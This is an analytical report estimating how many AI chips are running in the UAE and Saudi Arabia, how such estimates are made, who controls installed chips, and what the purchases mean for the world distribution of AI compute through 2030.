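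Outsiders can roughly check their estimates against what a company has spent. Epoch AI uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the same total as in the worked example for Saudi Arabia. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this and the site for $12 billion. At that rate, a company that has spent $1 billion on a complete AI data centre should have about 26 MW of IT power. But few Gulf companies publish their AI spending separately.

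### From chips to H100-equivalents

Converting chips to H100-equivalents means multiplying their number by their speed relative to an H100. The speeds come from the manufacturers' data sheets, which are easy to misread. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Since most large training runs don't use the shortcut, Epoch AI halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. Nvidia rates the 72-chip GB300 system at 720,000 trillion with sparsity, which is 10,000 trillion a chip, or 5,000 trillion without it:

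$$\frac{5{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 2.5$$

Halving only one of the two speeds makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Chip names can cause an error of the same size. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually use "GB200" to mean a single GPU.

At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 100,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 253,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects the same figure for the first 200 MW. The match is weak confirmation, because both calculations rely on the same published 200 MW and the same family of chips.

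### Satellite images and permits

Satellite images can show whether a site exists and how far construction has got. Modern AI data centres need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where an analyst can count the units and fans. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and uses it as follows:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

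The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied. But the model first gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

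The estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 200 MW, that range is 143 to 280 MW, or 74,000 to 144,000 GB300s by TrendForce's figure.

In the United States, analysts can check their estimates against building and air-quality permits, which often list every backup generator. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Many other governments publish fewer such documents, so estimates for Gulf sites depend more on the images and on company statements.

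Stargate UAE shows how thin this evidence can be. Epoch AI has one high-resolution image of the site, taken on 16 November 2025, more than three months before the war with Iran began. It shows two partly finished buildings. Epoch AI lists the type of cooling as unknown, so its figure of 200 MW can't have come from the cooling model. The projected opening in December 2026 is based partly on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, whose completion had slipped by more than a year. As of 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still put the site's computing capacity at zero.

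Its projection of a full gigawatt by January 2028 is even less certain. It assumes that eight more buildings of 100 MW each would follow the first two on a staggered schedule, but in November 2025 there was no clear sign of work on any of them. It also assumes faster chips, because Stargate UAE's electrical power would grow fivefold while its computing capacity would grow eightfold, to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

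Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion. This rule excludes most of the Gulf's long-range targets, such as HUMAIN's 6 GW for 2034.

Outsiders tend to miss small sites, and until Stargate UAE opens, most of the Gulf's sites are small. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW may escape notice. HUMAIN's known clusters are far below that size, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. If the UAE moves some halls underground, they will be harder to find and measure from above.

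Other researchers can't easily reproduce these estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its general method but no detailed guide to reading satellite images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model only to companies.

### Suppliers' sales and customs records

Chip designers know how many chips they have sold, and the listed ones report revenue every quarter. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) draws on company results, analysts and press reports to estimate worldwide sales of the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The estimates are good for the world total, but they leave out Cerebras, Groq and Qualcomm, which all have Gulf customers.

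Sales figures are a much weaker guide to where the chips are. Epoch AI explains that a supplier books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. A regional sales table can therefore count chips that end up in Abu Dhabi as sales to Taiwan. Chips may also start running weeks or months after the sale, so sales figures overstate the number in use when purchases are growing fast.

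Nvidia reports on "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects accounted for about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But that figure includes Europe and Asia as well as the Gulf, and companies own most of the projects.

Epoch AI's chip-owner dataset divides the sales among buyers. Epoch AI uses it to calculate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset offers little information about the Gulf. It groups G42 and HUMAIN under "Other", along with dozens of smaller cloud companies, universities and ordinary businesses. It counts Microsoft's chips in the UAE under Microsoft and doesn't record which country any chip is in.

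Analysts can use customs records to estimate how many AI chips a country imports, because importers and exporters have to declare their goods. The declarations typically give a product category, a value and the country the goods come from or go to. An analyst chooses the categories that contain AI servers and divides their total value by a price per chip. At The Next Platform's prices, a GPU with its share of the server and network costs about $56,000, so $1 billion of imports would be about 18,000 chips.

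That calculation works only if all the imports are AI servers, but the categories also contain ordinary servers and parts, so the analyst has to guess the mix. The UAE is especially difficult because Dubai is a major re-export hub. A rack that Taiwan records as an export to the UAE may continue to Saudi Arabia or India. Epoch AI used customs records for its October 2026 estimates of where the world's compute is. For large economies such as the United States, the errors may partly cancel out, but a single shipment attributed to the wrong country could substantially change a Gulf state's total.

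### Epoch AI's GPU-cluster dataset

Much of what journalists have written about national stocks is based on another dataset, Epoch AI's "GPU clusters" (formerly "AI Supercomputers"). It lists the chips, power, owner and country of more than 500 large installations, which Epoch AI found through news articles, press releases, research papers and existing lists of supercomputers. As of March 2025, it covered only 10–20% of the world's existing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*. Epoch AI last updated it on 13 March 2026 and now directs users to the data-centre database instead.

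The dataset includes clusters that nobody has built yet. Epoch AI adds a planned cluster if it expects the finished system to be large enough, and marks it "Planned" in a status column. Construction doesn't need to have started, as it does for the newer database. Another column gives Epoch AI's view of how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described.

Adding up the rows for a country can count the same chips twice, because Epoch AI creates a new entry when an owner expands a cluster and keeps the old one. For its own analysis, Epoch AI therefore keeps existing and decommissioned clusters that are confirmed or likely, and drops planned systems, possible duplicates and groups of separate sites.

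### How the UAE came second in the world

In August 2025 TRG Datacenters, a data-centre company in Texas, published *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking based on this dataset. It put the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the UAE second with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. China came seventh with 400,000.

The ranking also gave the UAE 188,000 chips, which can't be right if the first figure is:

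$$\frac{23{,}100{,}000}{188{,}000} \approx 123\ \text{H100-equivalents per chip}$$

Saudi Arabia's figures imply 133 H100 equivalents per chip, which no chip reaches. A GB300 counts as 2.5, and the figures for France and India both give a believable 2.4.

Gaps in the dataset probably explain the difference. A company may announce a gigawatt site without saying how many chips it will contain. Epoch AI can still estimate the site's performance from its power, but may leave the chip count blank. According to its documentation, 95% of entries have H100-equivalents and only 90% have chip counts. If the giant Gulf projects had no chip counts, TRG's performance total included them but its chip total didn't.

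The power figures show that most of this capacity was only planned. TRG Datacenters credited the UAE with 6.4 GW, nearly nineteen times the average draw of all the country's data centres in 2025. Most of that is the 5 GW campus announced three months earlier. TRG may also have counted Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, as a separate entry, which would bring the two to 6 GW. This double count is a guess, because the ranking doesn't list its entries by status.

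TRG used 746 clusters, while Epoch AI describes its database as having a little over 500, which also suggests that TRG kept entries that Epoch AI's filter would have removed. Epoch AI's dataset page, *AI Supercomputers*, already cautioned in August 2025 that planned systems could change and deserved less confidence.

TRG's ranking is inconsistent with the world total and should not have been published. Its ten countries add up to 79 million H100-equivalents, more than five times the roughly 15 million that suppliers had sold worldwide by January 2026, according to The Decoder. The UAE's figure alone exceeds 15 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which used the same dataset without the planned systems, had ranked China second, with about 15% of the performance it covered.

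The press still repeated the ranking. Combs, in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*, reported that the UAE "has" 188,000 chips and 6.4 GW, and took this as a sign that the Gulf's ambitions were starting to succeed. Even the chip count, which implies much less computing capacity than 6.4 GW, is far too high for chips in use. Three months later, Microsoft had at most 21,500 running in the UAE, and G42 hadn't yet received its licence.

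### How many chips are running

The estimates below are for early December 2026. They count data-centre AI chips that have power and are doing useful work, whoever owns them. The low figures include only chips that operators have confirmed are running and a small allowance for HUMAIN's AMD cluster, whose size is secret. The high figures include nearly everything that could plausibly be running.

| Chips | Low: chips | Low: H100-equivalents | High: chips | High: H100-equivalents |
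|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, older Nvidia chips | 6,800 | 6,800 | 21,500 | 6,800 |
| Microsoft, GB300 | 0 | 0 | 7,500 | 19,000 |
| G42, GB300 | 0 | 0 | 35,000 | 88,000 |
| Aleria and others | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| **UAE total** | **6,800** | **6,800** | **69,000** | **126,000** |
| KAUST, Grace Hopper | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| HUMAIN, B300 | 470 | 1,200 | 6,470 | 16,200 |
| HUMAIN, AMD MI355X | 980 | 2,400 | 9,800 | 24,500 |
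| Others | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| **Saudi total** | **4,250** | **6,400** | **24,000** | **56,000** |

Both estimates count a B300, GB300 or MI355X as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and a Grace Hopper as one. They leave out Cerebras, Groq and Qualcomm chips, because it is unknown how many are in the Gulf. They also assume that Microsoft and KAUST have kept their older chips in service and that the war hasn't disabled any of them.

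Microsoft's 21,500 A100-equivalents in the UAE are counted as H100s and H200s in the low figure and as A100s in the high figure, which means more chips but the same computing power. The high figure also includes Microsoft's newer GB300s, assuming they arrived, and all 35,000 chips allowed by G42's November 2025 licence, assuming G42 received them and switched them on. Those 35,000 chips would fit into one of Stargate UAE's first two buildings. The 5,000 for Aleria and other owners is a guess.

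Microsoft's GB300s are probably running by now, more than a year after the licence. Adding them to the low estimate gives the UAE about 12,000 to 14,000 chips, which is a better minimum if some inference is acceptable. The main uncertainty is G42, whose chips provide 70% of the computing power in the high estimate and none in the low one.

For Saudi Arabia, the low figure counts HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud at its September size and assumes that a tenth of the first 25 MW of AMD equipment is running. The tenth is arbitrary, but some of the equipment must be running, because AMD and HUMAIN have confirmed that the cluster serves customers. The high figure assumes that all 25 MW is running, as are the 6,000 B300s due in the fourth quarter, and includes the same guess of 5,000 for other owners, such as universities and Aramco. Neither figure adds HUMAIN's December 2025 shipment separately, because those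 chips are presumably in the clusters already counted.

The high Saudi estimate leaves out the 18,000 GB300s of HUMAIN's first phase because HUMAIN didn't mention them when it described its operating clusters in September. G42 has never published such a description, so a missing mention is weaker evidence in its case. If the 18,000 GB300s are running, the high Saudi estimate rises to about 42,000 chips, or 101,000 H100-equivalents.

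Fully opening Stargate UAE's first phase would change the UAE's estimate far more. With 100,000 GB300s in place of G42's 35,000, the high estimate would reach 134,000 chips, or about 290,000 H100-equivalents.

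## Who controls the chips once they are installed

The high estimate for the UAE is 69,000 chips, of which Microsoft runs 29,000. Microsoft's chips are in the UAE, but the Emirati government can't use them for its own purposes unless Microsoft agrees. Up to five parties have some control over a chip like this: the state where it is installed, its owner, the operator who holds the administrator accounts, the tenant who pays for time on it, and the government that licenses its export.

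### What each party can do in a dispute

The host state can seize the chips, close the building or cut off the electricity, and nobody abroad can do much to stop it. Using the chips afterwards is harder. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* describes encryption and the management of its keys as crucial, because they leave control of the data with its owner. If a tenant keeps its keys in California, a government that takes over the building can't read the files on the servers. Its engineers would have to wipe the machines and rebuild the software without the operator's help.

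The owner can sell the chips, borrow against them or hire a different company to run them. But an Emirati owner would need US permission to sell its GB300s to a buyer in Riyadh.

The operator can act fastest, because administrator access lets it suspend a customer within minutes, even from another continent. The customer has little recourse beyond its contract. It can sue, stop paying or move its work elsewhere, though a customer as large as OpenAI could do the operator serious financial harm by leaving.

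The US government has no publicly known way to switch off an installed chip directly, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Washington can instead block software updates, repairs, spare parts and the next generation of chips, but this works slowly. If 5% of the working chips failed each year and were not replaced, about 27,000 of G42's 35,000 licensed GB300s would still work after five years. Losing access to newer chips would be a bigger disadvantage. Nvidia took about three years to get from the H100 to a chip 2.5 times as fast, and at that pace a new chip would be more than four times as fast as a five-year-old one.

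The US government can assert control over installed chips much faster if an American company operates them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. The UAE and the United States can therefore both claim authority over a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi. Whose orders prevail depends on which government can enforce them and how far Microsoft cooperates.

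The US government has shown that it will cut off foreign users of American AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A Gulf state's chips would have kept running, but the state would have lost access to those two models.

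Suppliers also set their own limits. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East points to the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over acceptable uses of its AI. The department could go to court, use its influence as a customer and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but it still couldn't settle the question alone. A Gulf ministry using the same models would face the same restrictions with less leverage to contest them.

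An operator's nationality also affects secrecy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the US CLOUD Act and China's National Intelligence Law apply based on who the provider is, not where the data is stored. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* applies this to users' queries. An oil company that uses AI to plan its trading reveals its production forecasts and hedging strategy in its queries. If an American operator logs them, American courts can demand the logs. ADNOC's new work with OpenAI on production and trading could create this kind of record, depending on who runs the system and what they store.

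### Three cases

| | G42's own chips | Stargate UAE, first phase | Amazon's planned chips in Riyadh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | UAE | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
| Owner | G42 | Not published; G42 or an American partner | Probably Amazon |
| Operator | G42, through Core42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Amazon Web Services |
| Main tenant | Core42's customers | OpenAI | Amazon's cloud customers |
| US export permission | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | No licence needed for Oracle and OpenAI; G42's exemption ends in April | Licence needed |
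| Who can stop service at once | G42 or the UAE | OpenAI, Oracle or the UAE | Amazon or Saudi Arabia |
| What the Gulf state keeps after a break with Washington | Working chips and the staff to run them, but no replacements | The site and its power; the chips too if G42 owns them or the UAE seizes them | The site and its power; the chips only by seizure |

The chips G42 owns give a Gulf state the most control. In a dispute with Washington, G42 could keep them running until failures and age wore out the cluster. But the condition on G42's exemption could remove this advantage. If G42 becomes a US company by April 2027, American law will also apply to the cluster's operator, and the UAE will have no large cluster clearly outside American jurisdiction.

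If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, it might have the right to replace Oracle as operator. That right would be of little use in a dispute if only Oracle's and OpenAI's engineers had the passwords.

### Location, provider and chip maker

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (June 2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, of Oxford and Aalto universities, tried to measure this kind of control across countries. They proposed asking how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chip vendors come from. They then counted the cloud regions of nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market.

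ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, spread across parts of the world including the Middle East. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suited to training, while nine had only chips for inference. But no Gulf state had AI chips in a cloud region run by a domestic provider. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries did.

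No Gulf state could have passed this test, whatever G42 had built, because the nine providers are three American, three Chinese and three European companies. The study acknowledges that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. It counts regions rather than chips, which gives a small cluster the same weight as a huge one.

The framework's three questions, which cover the data center's location, the provider's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality, are still useful for the Gulf. Microsoft's data centers in the UAE are local only in their location. Those of Core42 and HUMAIN also have a local provider. None has a local chip vendor, because Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm are all American. But the framework doesn't treat the operator separately, so it can't classify a case like Stargate UAE, where an Emirati company may own data centers that American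 companies run.

Richardson and colleagues examined who operates 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, existing and planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. The researchers use investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%.

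The dataset lists no operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the share run by American operators could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. If the projects with unknown operators resemble the rest, it is about three quarters. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators. The data predate the Gulf deals of May 2025, so they are better evidence of a worldwide pattern than of who runs the Gulf's AI chips now.

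### Bargaining power or deeper dependence

Supporters of the Gulf's strategy think hosting compute gives these states new leverage. Lehdonvirta told the New York Times that countries which produce compute could gain outsized influence, as oil producers have, because they would control access to a critical resource.

The best evidence that a government that can speed up construction has bargaining power is how much data centre owners gain from opening sooner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, opening a gigawatt site a year earlier would be worth $5 billion to its owner. Carnegie ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive locations, largely because big projects move fastest there.

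The host state's leverage lasts only as long as electricity is hard to get elsewhere and the Gulf delivers on time. Stargate UAE's first phase seems to be running late, and the war has given companies a reason to consider other locations. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, argues against moving AI work out of the region. But even a company that never moves can threaten to, which reduces the host's leverage.

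Critics reply that the Gulf states mostly host American capacity. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell products meant to give governments more control, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) concludes that these often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A ministry may have a data centre in its own capital but still need the vendor for chips, software and updates. The Gulf states also weaken their own position by competing with one another. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* contrasts their separate chip deals with OPEC, through which they have at times coordinated oil policy.

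The two sides also disagree about skill. G42 and HUMAIN run their own clouds, and a company learns much more from operating a cluster than from renting out a building. Abu Dhabi's AI university has also built K2 Think, a reasoning model, with G42 and Cerebras. ORF Middle East considers such models real achievements but places them at the level of deploying and applying AI, well above the chips in the technology stack. Powers reports that the state AI companies still can't find enough skilled people, even when they offer huge pay packages.

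On this evidence, the Gulf states have real bargaining power over where data centres go but very little over the chips inside them. They gain skills mainly where their own companies hold the administrator accounts.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem. A government divides its budget between data, compute, models and local norms, which together make up its sovereignty. It also chooses how open to be to foreign technology. Openness, O, brings benefits that grow ever more slowly, g ln(1 + kO), and an exposure cost that rises steadily, pO. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives:

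$$O^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\lambda\,p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, and λ is how much it minds risk. A government that values sovereignty more or fears exposure more should be less open. The paper recommends a middle level of openness, with safeguards, for Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

The Gulf's main difficulty, which the model leaves out, is that a state that cut itself off from foreign technology would get hardly any new chips at any price. In the model, a government can get compute by spending money, however closed it is to foreign technology. The exposure cost p is also fixed, whereas Washington can change the real one from year to year.

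### How far the oil comparison holds

Powers dates the Gulf's place in the American-led order from 1933, when Standard Oil of California won a concession to look for oil at Dhahran. Such concessions gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land and control over what it produced. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare the companies that held them with those that now sell governments "sovereign" clouds and AI factories. They worry that the sellers can define sovereignty on their own terms.

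They also note that the comparison is limited, because oil companies came for a resource in the host country's ground, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. This difference is smaller in the Gulf than elsewhere, since American companies go to Abu Dhabi largely for electricity, most of which comes from gas.

The oil concessions ended well for the host countries. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980. Political economists call this pattern an obsolescing bargain. A foreign company has more bargaining power than the host until it has made an investment it cannot withdraw, and then the advantage passes to the host. An oil field can keep producing for decades after a nationalisation, and the new owner can sell the oil to almost anyone.

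AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so the supplier regains bargaining power with each new generation. If the UAE seized a whole one-gigawatt site, it would gain about as many chips as its reported framework with Washington would allow into the country in a single year, and it would probably lose all later shipments.

The comparison holds better for the substations, power plants and buildings, which outlast the chips. It also holds for training local staff, since Aramco taught Saudi engineers who eventually ran the company, and that made the takeover workable. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology actually passes to the host country. For a Gulf data centre, a simple measure would be how many Emiratis or Saudis can run the cluster without the foreign partner, but none of the operators publishes that number.

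### Hedging with Chinese technology and open models

The Gulf states have kept some ties to China despite American pressure. Saudi Arabia never broke with Chinese companies the way G42 did. Huawei still has a role in the 5G network of the Saudi operator STC, and Aramco has put models from the Chinese company DeepSeek into its Dammam data centres. Alat, a subsidiary of the PIF, has a $2 billion venture with the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo to make servers. Even the UAE's break was partial. According to Powers, G42's ByteDance holding went to Lunate, another investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon.

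None of this replaces American AI chips, so it would do little to help a state that lost access to Nvidia, at least until Huawei can export AI chips in quantity. The hedge works much better for models, because the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy the way Anthropic withdrew its two models in June. K2 Think builds on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* identifies no contractual barrier to the combination.

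Open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but they are still useful. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot presented in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Hacking tests are only a rough guide to how K3 would perform in a ministry or an oil company.

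A state doesn't need many chips for this kind of insurance. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit in the memory of about ten B300s, so even HUMAIN's cloud of some 470 chips could hold dozens of copies. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026) argues for a deliberately small reserve of this sort, large enough to make a country's rules credible and its dependence reversible. The state's own people would have to run the reserve, so chips in an American company's hall wouldn't serve the purpose.

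Woodward and Rogoyski consider open models more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A Chinese developer could stop publishing its weights, which would leave users with an ageing model. The US government could also make future chip approvals depend on which models a buyer runs. A government that has built its services around Qwen would find it costly to switch.

Investing in Europe is another way the UAE could reduce its reliance on American models and clouds. MGX has invested in the French developer Mistral, and the UAE has committed at least $35 billion to data centres in France. However, Mistral also trains its models on Nvidia's chips.

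### Protecting model weights in the Gulf

A closed model's weights have to be in the data centre that runs it. Microsoft says it uses its GPUs in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some valuable weights are probably in the country already. The planned xAI site in Saudi Arabia would go beyond running models, because xAI means to train new versions of Grok there. OpenAI also runs its most advanced open models from Saudi data centres, according to Powers, but anyone can download their weights.

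The main danger is that someone copies a model's weights. The weights of a closed model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, and a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send them abroad in under 40 minutes. Operators can make this much harder by limiting outgoing traffic, since a service that returns only text needs little bandwidth. At a cap of one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 32 days even if the thief used the whole connection, and almost nine years if the thief hid the copy in 1% of the traffic.

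A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk of model weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips can only use them decrypted. Recent Nvidia GPUs support confidential computing, which shields data during processing. It works well against a dishonest administrator or another customer sharing the hardware, but less well against someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it.

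A host state that wanted to steal a model's weights would be harder to stop than an ordinary thief, because its security services can vet the staff, enter the building and order a local company to cooperate. There is no public evidence that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has tried this, and a government caught doing so could lose its chip supply. But export controls are designed mainly to keep chips and computing time from China, and Core42's published assurances about physical security offer no protection against the government that gave them.

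American developers can protect themselves by keeping their best models out of Gulf data centres. Customers there would get older models or send their questions to servers in the United States. Using American servers would add little delay, but it would remove much of the reason for a Gulf government to want the chips at home.

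## What the purchases do to the distribution among states

The purchases have so far hardly changed which states have computing power. The high estimates for the UAE and Saudi Arabia add up to 182,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.4% of the world's AI compute. If every project planned for 2030 were built, the Gulf's share would rise to about 3%, but foreign companies, mostly American, would own about three-quarters of that capacity.

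### Where the world's AI compute is

The United States has almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute. China's share varies between 5% and 15%, depending on the method.

| What the measure covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Compute that ended up in the country since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | About 10% |
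| Compute that companies owned at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 71% (five largest owners only) | Just over 5% |
| The same ownership data, in gigawatts | Not published | 11.5% |

Epoch AI published the cluster figures, which come from a dataset with low coverage. The customs-based figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are the newest. Their 72% is close to the five hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, because the 72% counts chips by location and the 71% counts them by owner. Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi are therefore included only in the 71%, and xAI's chips in Memphis only in the 72%.

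China's 5% share excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and would raise its share to 9% or 10%. China's share is also higher when measured in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

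By the customs-based estimate, all other countries together have about 18%.

### The Gulf's share today

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world therefore had about 20 million. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grew at the same rate in 2026, it would reach:

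$$20\ \text{million} \times 2.5 = 50\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

This total counts chips sold, including some that aren't running yet, so it slightly understates the Gulf's share. If the world's stock only doubled in 2026, all the shares below would be a quarter larger.

The low estimate for the UAE also omits an Abu Dhabi government cloud that Oracle runs for the emirate's Department of Government Enablement. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Washington think tank's index of government-backed projects, lists the cloud as operational, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Including it adds about 10,000 H100-equivalents and brings the low estimate to 17,000. The high estimate already allows for 5,000 chips from smaller owners, which is enough to cover this cluster.

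A count of Emirati-owned chips excludes Microsoft's and includes those that Emirati companies own abroad. The Emirati company Core42 had 18 MW at its New York site before the current expansion, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). If the site's chips are similar to Nvidia's B300s, it has about 7,800 of them, equivalent to 20,000 H100s.

In the table below, "usable compute" means chips that a Gulf company or government has reserved by contract, or that it owns and hasn't rented to foreigners.

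| | Located | Owned | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 17,000–126,000 | 0–120,000 | 10,000–120,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6,400–56,000 | 6,400–56,000 | 4,000–56,000 |
| Both | 23,000–182,000 | 6,400–176,000 | 14,000–176,000 |
| Share of 50 million | 0.05–0.36% | 0.01–0.35% | 0.03–0.35% |

The UAE's figure is zero because no Emirati owner has published a count of the Nvidia chips it has running. The Saudi figures for owned chips include HUMAIN's whole AMD cluster, though AMD and Cisco have a stake in it. Qatar has no publicly known AI cluster of comparable size.

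Whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia ranks higher depends on the estimate and on what is counted. On the low estimates, the UAE has more chips on its soil, but Saudi Arabia owns more. On the high estimates, the UAE leads on both measures and in usable compute. But if OpenAI rented all 35,000 of G42's licensed chips, the UAE's usable compute would fall to 32,000 H100-equivalents, well below Saudi Arabia's 56,000.

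None of these counts measures government control directly. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar gaps between location and ownership across the AI supply chain. Swiss companies are active in nine parts of the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are active in one part, while four parts have activity in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither where a company is headquartered nor where it operates is enough to give a government control.

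Even on the high estimates, the UAE and Saudi Arabia together have an eighth of the computing power of a single American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

### Two cases for 2030

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the world's AI data centre capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. It projects that growth will slow to 25% a year by then, which implies roughly 300 GW in 2030.

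In the first case, Gulf states and their partners build everything they have announced for 2030. This totals 9.2 GW, made up of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft's separate 200 MW, HUMAIN's target of 3 GW and about 1 GW for Qatar's 300,000 chips. In the second case, the Gulf has only the chips the US had licensed by December 2026. These are the 70,000 GB300s for G42 and HUMAIN, plus the much smaller numbers Microsoft, Oracle and KAUST have bought. Together they draw about 0.2 GW.

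| Case for 2030 | Located | Owned | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced projects | 9.2 GW (3.1%) | 2.2 GW (0.7%) | 0.9 GW (0.3%) |
| Only licensed chips | 0.2 GW (0.07%) | 0.16 GW (0.05%) | 0.06 GW (0.02%) |

The ownership figure for the first case assumes that G42 gets a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, as in the reported framework with Washington, and that Qai gets a third of Qatar's chips. It also assumes that HUMAIN gets 28% of the Saudi capacity, the share of its announced projects that are for its own cloud or its ventures with chip suppliers. The usable compute figures for both cases assume that Gulf owners sell 60% of their capacity to foreigners, a guess taken from the share of Aleria's customers outside the UAE.

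Neither case is likely. The first requires HUMAIN to grow from about 26 MW to 3 GW in four years. The second is unlikely because the UAE's approved buyers no longer need licences and the US has already agreed to license Qatar's chips. Those chips alone would raise the second case to 1.2 GW, or 0.4%.

A country has to keep buying chips to hold its share of the world's computing power. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold in a year, a country that buys nothing loses 60% of its share.

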